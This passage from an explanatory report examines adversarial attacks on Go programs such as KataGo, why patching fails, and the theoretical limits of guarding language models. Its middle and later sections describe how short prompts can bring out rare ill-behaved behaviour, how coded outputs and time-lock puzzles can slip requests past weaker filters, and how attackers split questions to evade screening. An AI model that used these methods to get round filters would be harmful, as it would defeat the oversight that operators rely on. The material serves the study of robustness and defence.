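Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of weakness in the December 2023 network. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally take one back, but doing so would recreate an earlier board position, which Go's superko rule forbids. The adversary uses the delay to bring a dead group back to life. KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

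The gift adversary won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 visits, which is well above the superhuman threshold, but its win rate dropped sharply when KataGo searched more than about 1,000. The researchers had started its training from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack, to encourage it to explore.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. By May, this had patched both attacks. The gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 per cent. But a further 293 GPU-days of adversary training then produced the ring attack in the table's last row. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that KataGo began to release in May.

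Pelrine also tried to reproduce the new attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. The ring attack developed for that network took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The attack developed for its successor uses a bigger ring, and it worked at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo played without search. So training on ring positions had not protected KataGo even from an unaided human expert.

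### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Wu had to keep KataGo useful for ordinary players, so he trained it on relatively few attack positions. Tseng and colleagues gave robustness more weight. They started with the network that the original ring adversary had beaten. In each round, they trained the defender on games against the latest adversary (18 per cent) and against itself (the rest) to preserve its general skill. They then froze the defender and trained the adversary to beat it.

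The defender soon won more than 95 per cent of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits per move, and it continued to beat the older ones. But it rarely reached 100 per cent, even though its opponents played badly by ordinary standards.

After the ninth round of retraining, the researchers trained one more adversary against the final defender. It won 59 per cent of games when the defender used 4,096 visits per move, and 42 per cent at 65,536 visits. The defender had also lost some general skill. The original KataGo beat it in 66 per cent of games when both used 4,096 visits per move.

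The next table compares how much computation each side used. Its last column gives the most search the defender used while the adversary was training, a rough measure of how strong an opponent the adversary had learned to face.

| Round | Retraining the defender (GPU-days) | Training the next adversary (GPU-days) | Attack cost ÷ defence cost | Most visits faced in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
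| 1 | 61 | 238 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 27 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 27 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 149 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 72 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 8 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 25 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 10 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 12 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | 18 | |

Attacks required more compute after the first three rounds, but the increase wasn't steady. In round 4, the adversary needed more than four times as much training as in round 3 to face a Go program using the same amount of search. About 420 GPU-days of that training were probably avoidable, because the researchers started the adversary against opponents that were too strong. Even without those GPU-days, the training needed nearly tripled.

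By rounds 6 and 8, the researchers had begun to set a rough limit on each adversary's training, and these two never advanced beyond opponents using 16 visits. The small amount of compute they used therefore doesn't show that the attacks were easy. In round 9 the researchers allowed more training, and the adversary advanced to opponents using 512 visits. It could also beat every earlier defender, including those that had held off their own adversaries well. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that some of the middle adversaries had got stuck on poor versions of the attack.

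In every round, finding the new attack took more computation than training the program against the previous one. Over the whole experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. So for Go, attacks take more computation to find than to patch, if the defender is given each attack and only has to retrain.

A defender who also has to find the attacks needs much more compute. Tseng and colleagues put the total for their final defender at 28,296 GPU-days. Training the original KataGo network took 21,681 of these, and retraining it took only 282. Almost all of the rest, about 6,300, went on training the adversaries. The last adversary took compute equal to 26 per cent of the total, counting all the earlier adversaries it was built from.

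An outsider would not have the earlier defenders to practise on, so the researchers also trained two adversaries that played only the final defender. The first, called the "atari" adversary, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits after a total of 1,401 GPU-days of training, or 5 per cent of the compute used to train the defender. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent. The second won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. The nine rounds seem to have protected the defender against these new adversaries when it searched deeply, but the researchers could not tell whether more training would have overcome that protection. The original ring adversary had made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo at high visits.

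The atari adversary leaves many of its own stones "in atari", meaning that their group has one liberty left. The defender builds a large ring that includes bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with a gap of two empty points between them. A bamboo joint is normally secure because if the opponent plays one of the empty points, the defender can play the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to split one of the joints. The defender connects as usual, which fills the ring's last liberty, and loses the whole ring on the next turn. It could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari.

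### Changing the type of network

Wu had suggested that the weakness might come from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn a local method for deciding whether a group is alive that fails on a large ring. A vision transformer, another type of image network, might avoid the weakness if the convolutional design was the cause, because each patch of the board can draw directly on information from every other patch.

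Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch through self-play, which took 563 GPU-days. They estimated that at 65,536 visits per move it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. Yet the original ring adversary, which had never played a transformer, beat it in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. A version of that adversary trained for another 409 GPU-days won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand, and found it the easiest of his targets.

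The researchers isolated the problem with two nearly identical positions on an 11-by-11 board. In the first, White had a ring and Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White an average 79.9 per cent chance of winning. In the second, they swapped one stone to break the ring, and the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent, which was about right. So the transformer could judge most of the position correctly but made a large error when the stones formed a ring.

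The transformer's vulnerability is good evidence that the convolutional design isn't the cause, though a much deeper transformer might still do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is training by self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents with the same habits and blind spots, so it may seldom encounter a ring that its opponent is trying to capture. The vulnerability appeared early in the transformer's training and did not shrink as the program became stronger.

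### How far the Go results generalise

None of the three defences reached the standard of an ordinary amateur, who can beat the ring attack almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring. They fell short even though Go should, in several ways, be an easy place to build a robust system. An attacker can only make legal moves, the rules determine exactly who won, and one player's gain is the other's loss. KataGo was also already far stronger than any human, and its defenders knew which weakness to work on first. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* concludes that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in more open-ended settings.

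That is a reasonable inference, but other features of these experiments helped the attackers. They could play an unchanging copy of the target as often as they liked and use its network to predict its moves. A company that runs a model as an online service can limit access, watch for suspicious use and change the model during an attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest studying defences that update while the attacker is still searching.

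Self-play may also make Go programs unusually vulnerable. Researchers have trained strong poker and Stratego programs with other methods. Some of these methods look for strategies that no opponent can exploit, and others train a program against a varied population of opponents. Tseng and colleagues consider both approaches promising for Go but did not test them. There is some evidence that other Go programs trained by self-play have the same problem as KataGo. In 2022, Timbers and colleagues used a similar attack on a private replica of DeepMind's AlphaZero and won 65 per cent of Go games when the replica used 800 visits per move.

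The results on small boards limit the claim that skill doesn't bring robustness. The ring and gift attacks worked only on boards of at least 11 by 11. KataGo's developer thinks the program has come close to solving the game on an 8-by-8 board, where there may be few serious mistakes left to exploit. A system that plays almost perfectly should be hard to beat by any method. On a full-sized board, KataGo is much better than people but still far from perfect.

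The defenders may also have done too little. In the nine-round experiment, retraining used only 1.3 per cent as much computation as training the original KataGo network, and Wu devoted less than one per cent of practice games to attack positions. Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more computation to gain each percentage point of win rate against the patched May 2023 network than against the original. They thought much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks on KataGo require too much computation to be practical.

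The researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports one encouraging result, that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy. A defender who could efficiently generate enough varied attacks might be able to train against all of them. But KataGo had already seen many variations of the ring attack by May 2024, and another variation still beat it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a successful defence would need either a much more efficient way to find varied attacks or a training method that lets the program learn more from each one.

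## Why does patching one weakness leave others?

KataGo's defenders relied mainly on adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against it so that it learns to withstand them. The method has an exact objective, but developers can only approximate it, which explains much of why the defenses failed.

### The objective and its approximation

Since an attacker picks the permitted change d that makes the loss L(f(x + d), y) largest, a defender wants parameters θ for which even this largest loss is small. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) writes the defender's problem as

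min over θ of E[ max over permitted d of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ],

where E is the average over ordinary examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's search, and the outer minimum is training.

Developers approximate this in a loop. They attack each training image with a method such as projected gradient descent, adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, and then attack the adjusted model. A single step along the gradient only crudely approximates the inner maximum. Longer searches, or several kinds of attack together, come closer.

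A search returns only the worst change it finds, and another change may have a much higher loss. Suppose three changes to a picture fool a model, with losses of 5, 4 and 3, and the search finds only the first two. Training reduces those two losses to 0.1. The worst loss in the developer's records is now 0.1, but the third change still has a loss of 3, or more if the retraining happened to make it more damaging. The Go defender went through something similar in each of its nine rounds.

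Even a perfect search would leave gaps, because the objective covers only the training examples and the permitted changes. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) studied data that lie on a low-dimensional surface inside a higher-dimensional space. Many directions lead off such a surface, and a model can classify points on it well while misclassifying points just beside it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that training on small neighbourhoods around the examples uses data inefficiently.

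They also proved that robustness to changes that are small by one measure trades off against robustness to changes that are small by another. For example, an attacker might brighten all 10,000 pixels of a picture by 0.01, or brighten one pixel by 1. The second attack is 100 times bigger when measured by the largest change to any pixel, but the first is 100 times bigger when measured by the sum of all the changes. A developer who trains a model only on changes of up to 0.01 per pixel never shows it the second attack.

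With language models, the inner search is much weaker. Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that people searching manually still found worse failures than automated methods did. Developers can't have people search for attacks millions of times during training, so many defences train models on attacks that have already succeeded, and quick patches for newly reported attacks often target only those attacks.

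### How a patch can go wrong

A model retrained on collected attacks learns whatever separates them from ordinary inputs, and that may be an incidental detail. Suppose every recorded attack on the book club's assistant asks it to play a retired detective. Retraining may teach the assistant to refuse any request that mentions a retired detective. It will then resist every recorded attack, but a member who asks it to play a retired judge may still learn the murderer's name.

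A patch can also hide the gradient and leave the weakness in place. Suppose the developer of the program that sorts cats from dogs makes it output only "cat" or "dog" instead of a score. A tiny change to a pixel now almost never alters the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and a gradient attack stops at its first step. But the change that moved a dog's score from −4 to 6 still turns the answer into "cat". An attacker can find that change by searching on a similar model that outputs a score. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned about this in their 2018 paper "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security".

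Some patches work by making the system worse. Rando and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. Milder versions of this problem are common. The book club's assistant may now refuse innocent questions about retired detectives, and the retrained KataGo lost most of its games against the original. A patch that narrows what the system can do may be worth having, but its success rate against attacks does not measure how much ability the system lost.

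### Errors in high-dimensional spaces

Better training might fix all of these faults, but several groups have asked whether there is a more fundamental obstacle. Their most intuitive answer comes from geometry.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduces a task simple enough to analyse completely. Two spheres in 500 dimensions share a centre, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3, and a network must classify which sphere a point lies on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points, but a gradient attack that moved only along the sphere still found some. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error the attack found was on average 0.18 away, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

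They then proved a limit that holds for every possible classifier on this task. If a share μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For an error rate of 1 per cent and n = 500, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Two random points on the same sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

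This happens because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator. Each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. The error region farthest on average from the other points is a round cap at one pole, and a cap containing 1 per cent of the points starts only 2.33 standard deviations above the equator. A random point is on average about 6 degrees of arc from such a cap in 500 dimensions, compared with about 79 degrees on an ordinary globe.

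So on these spheres, a patch that moves the errors around without lowering the error rate cannot push them beyond the limit. Lowering the error rate does raise the limit, but cutting it from one in a hundred to one in a billion raises the limit only from 0.10 to 0.27.

The result doesn't rule out robustness even here, because an attacker can't find errors in a classifier that makes none. A simpler network whose form suited the problem learned the task perfectly when it had an endless supply of fresh examples. Gilmer and colleagues then started one such network from a perfect solution and trained it in the ordinary way. Its average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps their attack could find errors. Later training can therefore undo a patch even when it improves the system on average.

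How much of this carries over to real pictures is doubtful. For a standard set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that covered 1 per cent of images and was on average 6.59 away from the images. An ordinary trained network made errors on 0.7 per cent of images, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away. So the geometry of the digits allows far more robustness than that network had. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, likewise treats the sphere result as a warning that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

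### Fragile patterns and robust rules that are hard to learn

Ilyas and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2019, based on "non-robust features", which may also help attacks transfer between models. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) says their finding challenges the view that adversarial changes are just artefacts, because models can learn from them as they learn from any other feature. For example, a faint texture might really be more common in pictures of cats, so a network gains accuracy by using it. An attacker can then add that texture to a picture of a dog to mislead the network.

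If this is right, the weakness is part of what makes the model accurate. A developer who trains the model to ignore one such texture removes useful evidence, and training for accuracy then pushes the model towards other faint patterns. This would explain why patches are local and why they tend to reduce ordinary accuracy. The explanation fits small changes to images well, but how it would apply to KataGo's mistakes about large rings is less obvious, because those look more like the result of missing experience than of relying on useful patterns.

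A robust rule may also exist but be out of reach of any practical training method. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a classification task with this property. The task is like sorting parcels that each carry their destination twice, once on a loose sticker and once in a cipher woven into the wrapping. Anyone can learn to sort by sticker, but a prankster can swap the stickers. The wrapping is much harder to tamper with. In principle, a few parcels contain enough information to identify the cipher, but working it out might take longer than anyone has.

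Their proof covers learners that use statistical queries, which learn from averages over the data rather than from individual examples. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaces that restriction with a standard assumption from cryptography, and its robust classifier withstands changes about as large as the examples themselves. In both tasks the obstacle is computation, so collecting more data would not solve the problem.

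These tasks were built to be hard, and nobody has shown that recognising animals or refusing harmful requests has the same structure. The results therefore show a possible cause of the failures, but not that it explains the failures of any particular model. They do show that even when a robust classifier exists, plenty of examples and ordinary effort may not be enough to find it.

### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

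Training a language model to behave well often makes bad behaviour rare without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether rarity protects against an attacker. They describe the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the small weight of the first.

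A prompt changes the weights. If its sentences are more typical of P₋ than of P₊, the model's continuation shifts towards P₋, in the same way that evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. Wolf and colleagues use β for the least average amount by which each sentence of ill-behaved text distinguishes the components, on a logarithmic scale. They prove that some prompt brings the model's average behaviour within ε of the ill-behaved component's level, and that a length of

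(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is enough.

Their experiments on Llama models suggested values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With values of 24 and 10, the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of about 4 in 100 billion, and each sentence multiplies its odds by about 22,000. Two sentences raise its weight to about 2 per cent, and a third makes it about 400 times as likely as the alternative. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.8 sentences, and it would give 3.5 if further training made the behaviour a thousand times rarer.

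Some common safeguards only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. An instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, adds an amount proportional to its own length. Generating n replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds only log(n)/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was five times as large in a model with safety training as in one without it. They conjecture that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

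The theorem depends heavily on the model's distribution containing an ill-behaved part that remains ill-behaved after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest. Any distribution can be split in two mathematically, but nobody can extract a part that meets these conditions from a real model. For their test on Llama 2 13B, Wolf and colleagues instead sampled prompts from a copy of the model trained to behave badly. The original model shifted towards the bad behaviour after about three sentences, as the theory predicted, which supports the mechanism for the behaviours they tested. The theorem also covers only the model itself, so a separate filter could still stop a prompt before it reaches the model.

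### Filters weaker than the model they guard

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines the limits of a filter that judges a model's output by its meaning. Suppose a book club member and the assistant agree on a code in which a remark about roses names the murderer. The filter receives only the remark about roses. For any harmless text, there is some code that turns it into a forbidden one. So if users may have any code, and the filter has to block every text that some user could decode into something forbidden, it must block everything or nothing.

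This holds even for outputs of limited length, but using such a code is demanding for both the attacker and the model. The model must apply the code accurately, which Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the models of 2023 often could not do without tools. If the code is completely arbitrary, the code book contains much of the secret. A member who already has a table matching "roses" to the gardener needs very little from the assistant. The practical danger comes from short, simple codes, some of which a filter can try to decode.

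Glukhov and colleagues also describe attacks that need no code. The member could ask in separate conversations whether each suspect has an alibi and work out the murderer from the answers. Each answer is harmless on its own, so a filter that examines them one at a time has nothing to block.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a limit on filters that use less computation than the model they protect. Operators generally want such filters because screening every message with a system as large as the main model would be expensive. In the proof, an attacker hides a request inside a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can make quickly but which takes a long time to solve.

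The puzzle is to compute r^(2^t) mod n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the only known way to get the answer is to square r t times in a row, and extra computers don't speed this up. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. For example, with n = 3 × 11 = 33, r = 2 and t = 5, squaring five times gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The maker can instead reduce the exponent 2⁵ = 32 modulo (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20, which leaves 12, and compute 2¹² mod 33 = 4. When t is in the billions, the shortcut avoids nearly all of the squaring.

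Ball and colleagues disguise the time-lock puzzle as an ordinary prompt by using it in place of the random choices used to generate one. A model with time for t squarings can recover the hidden request, but a filter with much less time cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one if such puzzles are as secure as cryptographers believe.

The result is limited because the researchers also designed the model, which looks for puzzles in its prompts, solves them and obeys what it finds. They concede that this may be contrived. The theorem proves that such models can exist, but not that commercial models are among them, or that a filter that uses little computation fails against the disguises real attackers use. A second theorem covers filters on outputs, including filters that run for longer than the model, but it relies on a definition of harm built around the same kind of puzzle. The paper's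 broad conclusion, that no filter outside a model can make it safe, goes further than these constructions justify. They do justify the narrower conclusion that an operator who gives the filter less computation than the model leaves room for requests that only the larger model can decipher.

### Can a finite set of rules ever be enough?

The broadest claims come from computability theory, which studies what questions an algorithm can always answer. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers above 2 one by one and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled.

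*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines a perfect guard as one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The paper proves that, for a model able to produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text is forbidden. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action. Any guard that blocks every such program must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

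Real products limit the length of their answers, so there are finitely many possible outputs and a perfect guard does exist, if only as an impossibly large table. Similarly, Pérez-Acle shows that when programs have a time limit, a checker can always reach the right verdict, but for some programs it needs almost the whole time limit. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that these delays came from programs designed to cause them and were not typical.

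The best-known argument of this kind comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publicised it in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The argument concerns the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt. For large n, this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. But if a checker could verify it for even one of them, a program shorter than n could search for that prompt and print it, which would contradict the statement. So the checker can never verify some true statements about forbidden prompts.

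Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that can print a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without determining that length. For example, a rule against any prompt containing the word "murderer" blocks infinitely many prompts, including ones that no short program can print. The theorem also applies to a filter that blocks every prompt, even though no prompt can evade that filter.

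Part of the conclusion still holds. Vassilev observes that adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt gives a longer forbidden prompt, so no finite list of exact prompts can cover them all. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves the same for lists of dangerous programs. But a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases, as the rule about "murderer" does. Amer and colleagues state the stronger result more carefully, requiring the guard to let harmless outputs through and specifying which policies the result applies to.

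### Proving that an attack exists and finding one

Even a correct proof that an attack exists doesn't show how hard the attack is to find. For example, trying every possible key would eventually unlock a file encrypted with a 128-bit key, but at a billion guesses a second this would take more than 10²¹ years on average, so nobody considers the encryption broken. A prompt that defeats a filter might be just as hard to find, or an attacker might find it in an afternoon.

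Amer and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't establish how likely a successful attack is or what resources it would take. Nor does it imply that a guard makes many mistakes. They show that, for any fixed pattern of ordinary use, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks harmless outputs as rarely as you like. That guard passes a long list of common harmless outputs and blocks the rest. Like the theorem, this result is only an existence proof, and someone would still have to compile the list.

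The other results differ in how much they show about the effort an attack takes. Wolf and colleagues limit the length of the prompt, and their attack is practical for someone who can train an ill-behaved copy of the model. The attack described by Ball and colleagues takes little computation, but it needs a model built to be vulnerable to it. Bubeck and colleagues' proof covers only the defender's effort. Gilmer and colleagues showed that errors are close by, which doesn't mean they are easy to find. They mention that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Their ordinary gradient attack still found nearby errors, so a defender can't rely on that kind of hardness either.

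The objection is therefore right about what the theorems prove, but it doesn't show that the systems researchers have broken are secure. The evidence that attacks are affordable comes from experiments, such as the searches against KataGo and the Best-of-N attacks on language models. The theorems would still be true if those searches had failed. NIST's own announcement sets the goal of making new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford. Vassilev's proof contains no method for constructing an attack, and it gives no reason to think this goal is achievable or unachievable.

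The theorems show that no company can guarantee its filter will catch every harmful program and pass every harmless one, however much it spends, unless it restricts the programs or their running time. Such restrictions can make provable guarantees possible.

### Does human perception show that robustness is attainable?

People seem to avoid these mistakes. Someone who sees the panda and its altered copy calls both pandas, and an amateur Go player notices that a ring of stones is in danger. If brains can avoid these mistakes, no law of geometry or computation makes them inevitable in these tasks.

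However, altered images can fool people too. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool several image classifiers at once. When they showed these photographs to people for less than a tenth of a second, the people also made more mistakes. This suggests that human vision shares some of the classifiers' weaknesses, at least at a glance, though people normally recover when they look for longer.

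The comparison also favours people, because nobody has attacked them with the same tools. Researchers could practise on a frozen copy of KataGo, but no one can do that with a person, or calculate which change to a picture would mislead that person most. The altered panda was designed to fool a network, and the adversary behind the ring attack had trained only against KataGo. When people recognise the panda, or amateurs beat the ring attack, they are resisting attacks designed for a different target.

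Human perception is good evidence that classifiers much more robust than today's can exist, but it doesn't show that training can find one. In the tasks that Bubeck and colleagues constructed, a robust classifier exists but no efficient learner can find it. Human vision developed through evolution and years of moving about in the world, and people don't know how to achieve the same robustness by training a network on labelled pictures.

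## Does the arithmetic of searching favour the attacker or the defender?

Nobody yet knows how to train a model that is as hard to fool as a person, so developers keep looking for weaknesses to patch while attackers look for weaknesses to use. A common argument in computer security is that attackers have the advantage because they need only one weakness, while defenders have to close them all. *Offense at Scale*, by the security company Irregular, applies this argument to AI, saying that attackers can concentrate on the weakest point but defence has to hold everywhere.

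The defender has more to do than the attacker, but how much more depends on how many weaknesses there are, how hard they are to find, and how long each one goes unpatched.

### A part-time attacker against an army

The best-known calculation is in Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He supposed that a large program such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy, who wants to break into an army's computer, can test for only 1,000 hours a year, while Brian, who defends it, can test for 10 million.

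With a million bugs in the system, a tester finds one every 1,000 hours on average, so Paddy finds about one a year. The chance that Brian misses a particular bug in H hours is e^(−H/M), where M is a billion hours. After a year Brian has found about 10,000 bugs, but the chance that they include Paddy's is only 1 − e^(−0.01), or 1 per cent. Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, both ten times too high for the numbers he assumed. His textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* has the correct figures.

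In another of the chapter's scenarios, Brian drafts 50,000 computer science graduates and reaches 100 million hours a year. He then has a 63 per cent chance of finding Paddy's bug within ten years, although Anderson writes that he will find it. By then Paddy will have searched long enough to find about ten bugs. The table shows the position after ten years if Brian fixes every bug as soon as he finds it.

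| Brian's testing per year | Chance that he has found a particular bug | Bugs Paddy knows and Brian doesn't, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million hours | 9.5% | 9.0 |
| 100 million hours | 63% | 3.7 |
| 500 million hours | 99.3% | 0.07 |

If a program has N bugs and each takes M hours on average to find, an attacker needs M/N hours on average to find one of them, while a defender needs about M hours to have a good chance of finding any particular bug. The defender therefore has to search roughly N times as long. Brian, the defender, puts in 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy, the attacker, but with a million bugs he needs to put in something like a million times as many. If the program had only 100 bugs, each just as hard to find, Paddy would need 10,000 years to find his first.

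Anderson considered three ways the defender might overcome the attacker's advantage. The first is that only 1 per cent of the bugs may affect security. Paddy, the attacker, would then need about 100 helpers to keep finding one such bug a year, which is still far less effort than Brian, the defender, puts in. The second is that a single change may remove a whole class of bugs, as when a new compiler stops a common kind of memory error. The third is that the part of the system that must be secure may be small enough to search completely. Developers of trained models have few fixes like the new compiler, because their patches tend to be local.

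The calculation treats all bugs as equally hard to find. In practice testers find the easy ones first, and Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* uses a model that allows for this. After t hours of testing and fixing, new failures appear at a rate of about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. The attacker's average wait for a new bug is then t/K, which doubles each time the defender doubles the total testing. The defender gains much more from testing here than in the earlier calculation, where Brian's first 10 million hours lengthen Paddy's average wait by only 1 per cent.

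The same formula suggests that if a search tool makes both sides λ times faster, and both have had it from the start, its effects cancel out, because the defender's past testing counts for λ times as much and the attacker searches λ times as fast. If only the attacker has the tool, they find the next bug λ times sooner.

Attackers may also have to get past more than one safeguard. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists this as an advantage for the defender, and needing only one success as an advantage for the attacker. If each safeguard lets through 1 per cent of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63 per cent against one safeguard and 0.01 per cent against three independent ones. But an attacker who can tell which safeguard stopped an attempt may be able to beat them one at a time and combine the results, which would take about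 300 attempts instead of a million.

### Weaknesses waiting for a patch

Brian also has to get his bugs fixed. Fixing the 10,000 bugs he finds each year would require a fix every 53 minutes, day and night, and Anderson jokes that Microsoft would start filtering out Brian's reports.

A simple queue model shows how patching time affects the number of open weaknesses. If attackers find weaknesses at an average rate a, and each stays open for an average time t, then the average number open is a·t. If the discoveries come at random and the developer works on all of them at once, the system has no open weaknesses for a fraction e^(−a·t) of the time. The next table assumes that attackers find an average of four weaknesses a month.

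| Average time open | Average number open | Share of time with none open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 | 1.8% |
| Half a month | 2 | 13.5% |
| A quarter of a month | 1 | 36.8% |
| An eighth of a month | 0.5 | 60.7% |
| 1.8 hours | 0.01 | 99% |

Halving the patching time, t, halves the average number of open weaknesses, and the share of safe time becomes the square root of what it was. The share is 13.5 per cent if patching takes half a month and 36.8 per cent if it takes a quarter of a month. Halving the rate of discovery would have the same effect. To be free of known weaknesses 99 per cent of the time, this developer would have to patch each one in under two hours.

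The result is worse if one team has to fix the weaknesses one at a time. If each fix takes half a month, the team can fix two a month while attackers find four, so about 24 are waiting after a year. Discoveries that come in batches leave longer periods with no open weaknesses. If attackers find four related weaknesses together about once a month, and the developer patches each batch in half a month, the average number open is still two, but 61 per cent of the time there are none.

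The time t also includes any delay before the developer learns of the weakness. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2005) cites an estimate that software flaws found by attackers take about a month on average to become known. If patching takes half a month, adding that delay raises the average number of open weaknesses from two to six. Even with instant patching, four would be open on average, so once patching is fast, noticing attacks sooner helps more than speeding up patching further.

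### Sparse or dense flaws

In the queue, attackers find weaknesses at a constant rate. Whether patching lowers that rate depends on how many flaws there are, the question in the title of Schneier's (2015) blog post, *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* If a program has 20 flaws, fixing one removes 5 per cent of them. If it has a million, as in Anderson's example, Brian's 10,000 fixes remove only 1 per cent. People who think flaws are sparse therefore expect patching to deplete the stock, while those who think they are dense expect it to make little difference.

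Rescorla argued that there was little sign that the supply of undiscovered flaws was being depleted. He took flaws in widely used software from a public database and studied how the rate of discovery changed as programs aged. The rate did not fall significantly in any of the four products he followed, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He then fitted a curve to all 1,391 flaws, which he expected to exaggerate depletion. The fit implies that half the remaining flaws would be found about every 2.8 years.

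He concluded that publishing a flaw so that people can fix it may do more harm than good. Publication tells every attacker about the flaw, and many users install patches late. If C_pub is the damage after publication, C_priv is the damage while only a few attackers know, and p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise rediscover the flaw, publication reduces the expected damage only if

p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

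For example, if secret use does half as much damage as public use, p must be above two-thirds. On Rescorla's most favourable curve, the chance that anyone rediscovers a flaw within a year is only 22 per cent.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested his claim on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritised security. They used its source code to date 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years and found that 87 were already in the first version studied. Developers fixed 51 of those old flaws in the first three years and 21 in the last three. The decline was statistically significant but slow, and the median lifetime of the old flaws was at least 2.6 years. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of the web browser Firefox. Both became more secure with age, although newer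 developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

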